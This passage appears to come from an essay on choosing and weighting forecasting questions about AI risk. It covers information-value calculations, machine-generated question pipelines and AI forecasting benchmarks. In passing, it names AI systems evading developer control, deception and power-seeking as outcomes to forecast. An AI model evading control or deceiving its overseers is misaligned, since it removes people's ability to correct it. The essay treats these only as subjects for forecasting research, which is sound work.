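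The solution is to value each question by what it adds to those already chosen. If S is the set so far, U the ultimate question and C a candidate, then:

added value of C = H(U | S) − H(U | S, C)

Here H(U | S) is the uncertainty about U that a forecaster expects to still have after learning the answers to every question in S. Statisticians call the difference conditional mutual information. When S is empty, this difference equals the ordinary value of information.

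Suppose U is whether AI will cause $100 billion of damage by 2040, and a forecaster gives it a 20% chance. She is considering three indicators:

- (a) Investigators report that an AI system evaded its developer's control. She expects this in 70% of the futures with the damage and 20% of the others.
- (b) A particular newspaper says that investigators have reported this. She expects the newspaper to be right about the report 95% of the time, whether or not the damage happens.
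- (c) A survey finds that most large companies let AI agents spend money without human approval. She expects this in 50% of the futures with the damage and 20% of the others, independently of (a) within each group.

The table gives each indicator's value as a percentage of her total uncertainty about U.

| Indicator | Value alone | Value added after (a) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Investigators' report | 17.7% | – |
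| (b) Newspaper story | 14.0% | 0% |
| (c) Survey of companies | 6.8% | 5.4% |

If she chose the two highest scores, she would pick the report and the newspaper story, which together are worth 17.7%, but the report and the survey together are worth 23.1%. The newspaper story adds nothing because it only repeats the report, with occasional mistakes.

Two questions can also be more informative together than separately. Suppose U happens exactly when two fair coins land differently. Learning how one coin landed doesn't change the probability of U, but learning how both landed determines whether U happens. If we ranked questions individually, we would reject the questions about both coins.

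Calculating all this for a large set is impractical, because four questions have only 16 combinations of answers but 20 have more than a million. One shortcut is to choose the best question first, ask forecasters to suppose they know its answer, and have them rate the rest again. Another is to check only the pairs within each topic, which means 43 pairs in the example instead of 190. Both shortcuts can miss combinations like the two coins, and the second also misses overlaps between topics.

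An organizer can keep overlapping questions but give them less weight in the total score, as Metaculus did for some questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters. Two versions of one question with different definitions are also worth keeping, as long as they count as one question toward the quota.

### Questions written by machines

AI has made questions very easy to write. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to produce 14,103 forecasting questions from the research plans behind 39 papers, or about 360 per paper. Claude proposed the questions, and GPT checked them for gaps, duplicates and unclear wording. But the questions still cover only 39 papers, and many of them depend on the same experiment.

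Bosse and colleagues built a more general system, which works in six steps:

1. It starts from 2,500 texts, of which 2,000 are news articles and 500 are explanations of company revenue forecasts.
2. An AI agent with web access suggests up to seven rough questions for each text. This produced 14,073 drafts.
3. Another agent adds background and resolution criteria.
4. Separate agents rate each question's quality, clarity and resolvability, and only questions with the top rating on all three continue.
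5. Software groups similar questions, and a language model removes the duplicates. This left 1,499 questions.
6. After the deadline, three agents look up the answer to each question, and a fourth decides if they disagree.

An expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand and found three that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues therefore estimated that about 96% of the system's questions are verifiable and unambiguous. By comparison, Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. The system also resolved four of the 100 incorrectly, for an estimated accuracy of about 95%. Experts who reviewed a separate sample accepted about 75% of the questions, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

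Machine-written questions can also help forecasters. When agents broke 500 of the questions into smaller ones and researched those first, the average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

### The old filters in the new prompts

The system's instructions contain most of the filters that human question writers use. Its prompts specify questions that resolve within about three months, from a source that will certainly exist by the deadline. They also specify that a person should be able to verify the answer in about ten minutes, and that the probability should be between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%.

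The prompts also call faithfulness to the original question "desirable", but say the agent should give priority to the other criteria and change thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain. They recommend replacing a concept that is hard to define with an easier one. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the agent could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. A blockade alone would then count as "no".

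Bosse and colleagues class timely resolution as a primary quality of a good question and relevance to decisions as a secondary one. This suits their purpose of testing AI forecasters, but it makes the set a poor guide to what matters. Of the 12 topics they sorted the questions into, the largest was regulatory and policy actions, with 22% of the questions. There were topics for hurricanes and space launches but none for AI. They acknowledge that starting from news favors current affairs over science and technology, and suggest AI development as a subject for future sets.

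A set of 113 Metaculus questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters has a similar slant. Under Murphy's classification, 35 are about domestic politics and 29 are about geopolitics and conflict, together 57% of the set. Only six are about science and technology, and one of those asks whether Starlink's website will list Lesotho as a country with service. Most of the questions resolved within one to eight weeks. The tournament covered a single quarter, so all were due by July 1, 2025, which ruled out questions about slow changes.

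### Systems that select for importance

*CruxBench* tests whether AI models can write questions that are informative as well as resolvable. Eight models each wrote an indicator for 293 Polymarket questions. The benchmark then measures how far the market price moved around the time each indicator resolved, and compares this with the average movement around a random time.

Across the eight models, between 86% and 95% of each model's indicators were resolvable, but only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 clearly beat random timing. The small Llama 3.1 8B did not, though 92.5% of its questions were resolvable, about the same share as for GPT-5.4. A high rate of resolvable questions is therefore weak evidence that a generator writes good ones.

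The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for random timing and 0.129 for someone who knew in hindsight when the price had moved most. More capable models tended to score higher, so today's models may well do better. The benchmark can't show whether models would write good indicators for AI extinction or loss of control, because it uses only resolved, heavily traded questions.

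Hillebrandt (2026), in *Paper-to-Forecast*, describes a system that selects for importance directly. It extracts draft questions from research papers and other texts, and an AI agent rates each surviving draft from 0 to 100 on six qualities:

priority = 0.25 × importance + 0.25 × neglectedness + 0.20 × tractability + 0.10 × soon + 0.10 × sudden + 0.10 × sharp

"Tractability" is how feasible it is to make a useful forecast. "Soon" is how quickly the question resolves, "sudden" is whether the outcome is a single event rather than a gradual change, and "sharp" is whether it could happen without warning. The system keeps at most three questions on any one topic. Other agents then look for flaws in the questions and revise or reject those that have them. A run on six sources, most of them about AI or biosecurity, reduced more than 300 drafts to 16 questions and cost about $15 to $30.

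The limit on each topic and the score for importance are improvements, but the system still applies the older filters first, ranking drafts by uncertainty, difficulty and whether public data could settle them before it considers importance. In the largest project, this step cut 75 drafts to 15.

The priority formula can also reject important questions. Suppose a question about people gradually becoming dependent on AI gets 100 each for importance and neglectedness, 20 for tractability, 0 each for "soon" and "sudden", and 50 for "sharp". Its total is 59, just below the system's minimum of 60. A question with only 60 for importance and 50 for neglectedness, but 90 each for tractability, "soon" and "sudden", and the same 50 for "sharp", would get 68.5 and pass.

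Publishing the formula lets anyone who disagrees with these weights change them. The choice of sources also affects the result. Seven of the 16 questions came from a web page about a fellowship in AI governance. The questions are due to resolve in late 2027, so nobody yet knows how accurate the system's forecasts are.

### Whether cheap AI forecasters end the shortage

Some people expect AI forecasters to solve the shortage of important questions. Running an AI forecaster on a dull technical question costs no more than running it on an election question, and the organizer does not need to offer prizes or attract a crowd. The forecaster can also do background research that nobody could score.

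AI forecasters are now good enough to make this plausible. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points. If this trend continues, a lack of willing forecasters will no longer be a good reason to leave out a question about alignment.

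However, the professionals and bots competed on 99 questions that resolved within months. No human or AI forecaster has a comparable record on questions about 2050.

Someone still has to decide what matters. In Hillebrandt's system, a person chose the sources and the weights, and Bosse and colleagues chose the news feeds and the three-month deadline for theirs. An organizer could ask an AI model to make these choices but would then have to decide whether to accept them. People with different values would disagree about that decision.

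Someone also has to decide how to settle each question. The three agents that resolved Bosse and colleagues' questions all ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and on their own they would have annulled none of the 1,499. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. They also resolved a question about US sanctions on Venezuela incorrectly because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Mistakes like this are more likely for obscure events, which may include early signs of trouble with an AI system.

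AI can therefore make it much cheaper to write and forecast questions. An organizer could use the savings to draft questions for the neglected quotas, use several models to check for missing outcomes, and pay people to judge questions that no public source can resolve.

### A record to publish with the set

Even a carefully balanced set leaves things out, and readers can't tell from the questions alone what is missing. Only about a third of safety benchmarks state which risks they exclude. Hillebrandt's system sets a good example by publishing its rejected drafts with their scores. But rejected drafts don't cover outcomes that nobody wrote a question for, so the organizer should also compare the finished set with the original list of outcomes.

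The record can fit on one page. It should begin with the purpose of the set, the source of the list of outcomes, the quotas, and the names of the people who chose them. The rest can be two short tables. Here is part of a record for the 20-question example, with a review due on June 1, 2027.

| Outcome covered | Questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems evade human control | 4 | Two depend on what companies disclose |
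| AI accidents | 2 | Small accidents may go unreported |
| AI replaces workers | 2 | Official figures arrive late |

| Outcome left out | Reason | What to do at the review |
|---|---|---|
| People gradually become dependent on AI | No agreed measure | Test survey questions |
| AI helps someone build a bioweapon | A precise public question could spread dangerous information | Ask a closed panel |
| An AI company hides a serious incident | No public evidence | Look for new reporting laws |
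| AI worsens local air pollution | Less important for this set's readers | Ask the readers again |

Readers need to know why each outcome was omitted. They can ignore one that is unimportant to them, but they need other evidence about an important one that nobody could turn into a question. Lack of time is also a useful reason to report. The Forecasting Research Institute dropped an expert's idea about power-seeking and deception for lack of time, and readers could easily take the omission as a sign that the experts weren't worried about these behaviors.

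The organizer should bring the review forward if a question resolves early, a source stops publishing, or an incident reveals a risk that isn't on the list. When a question resolves, its replacement should come from the same quota. Otherwise the set will drift back towards the topics that are easiest to write about.
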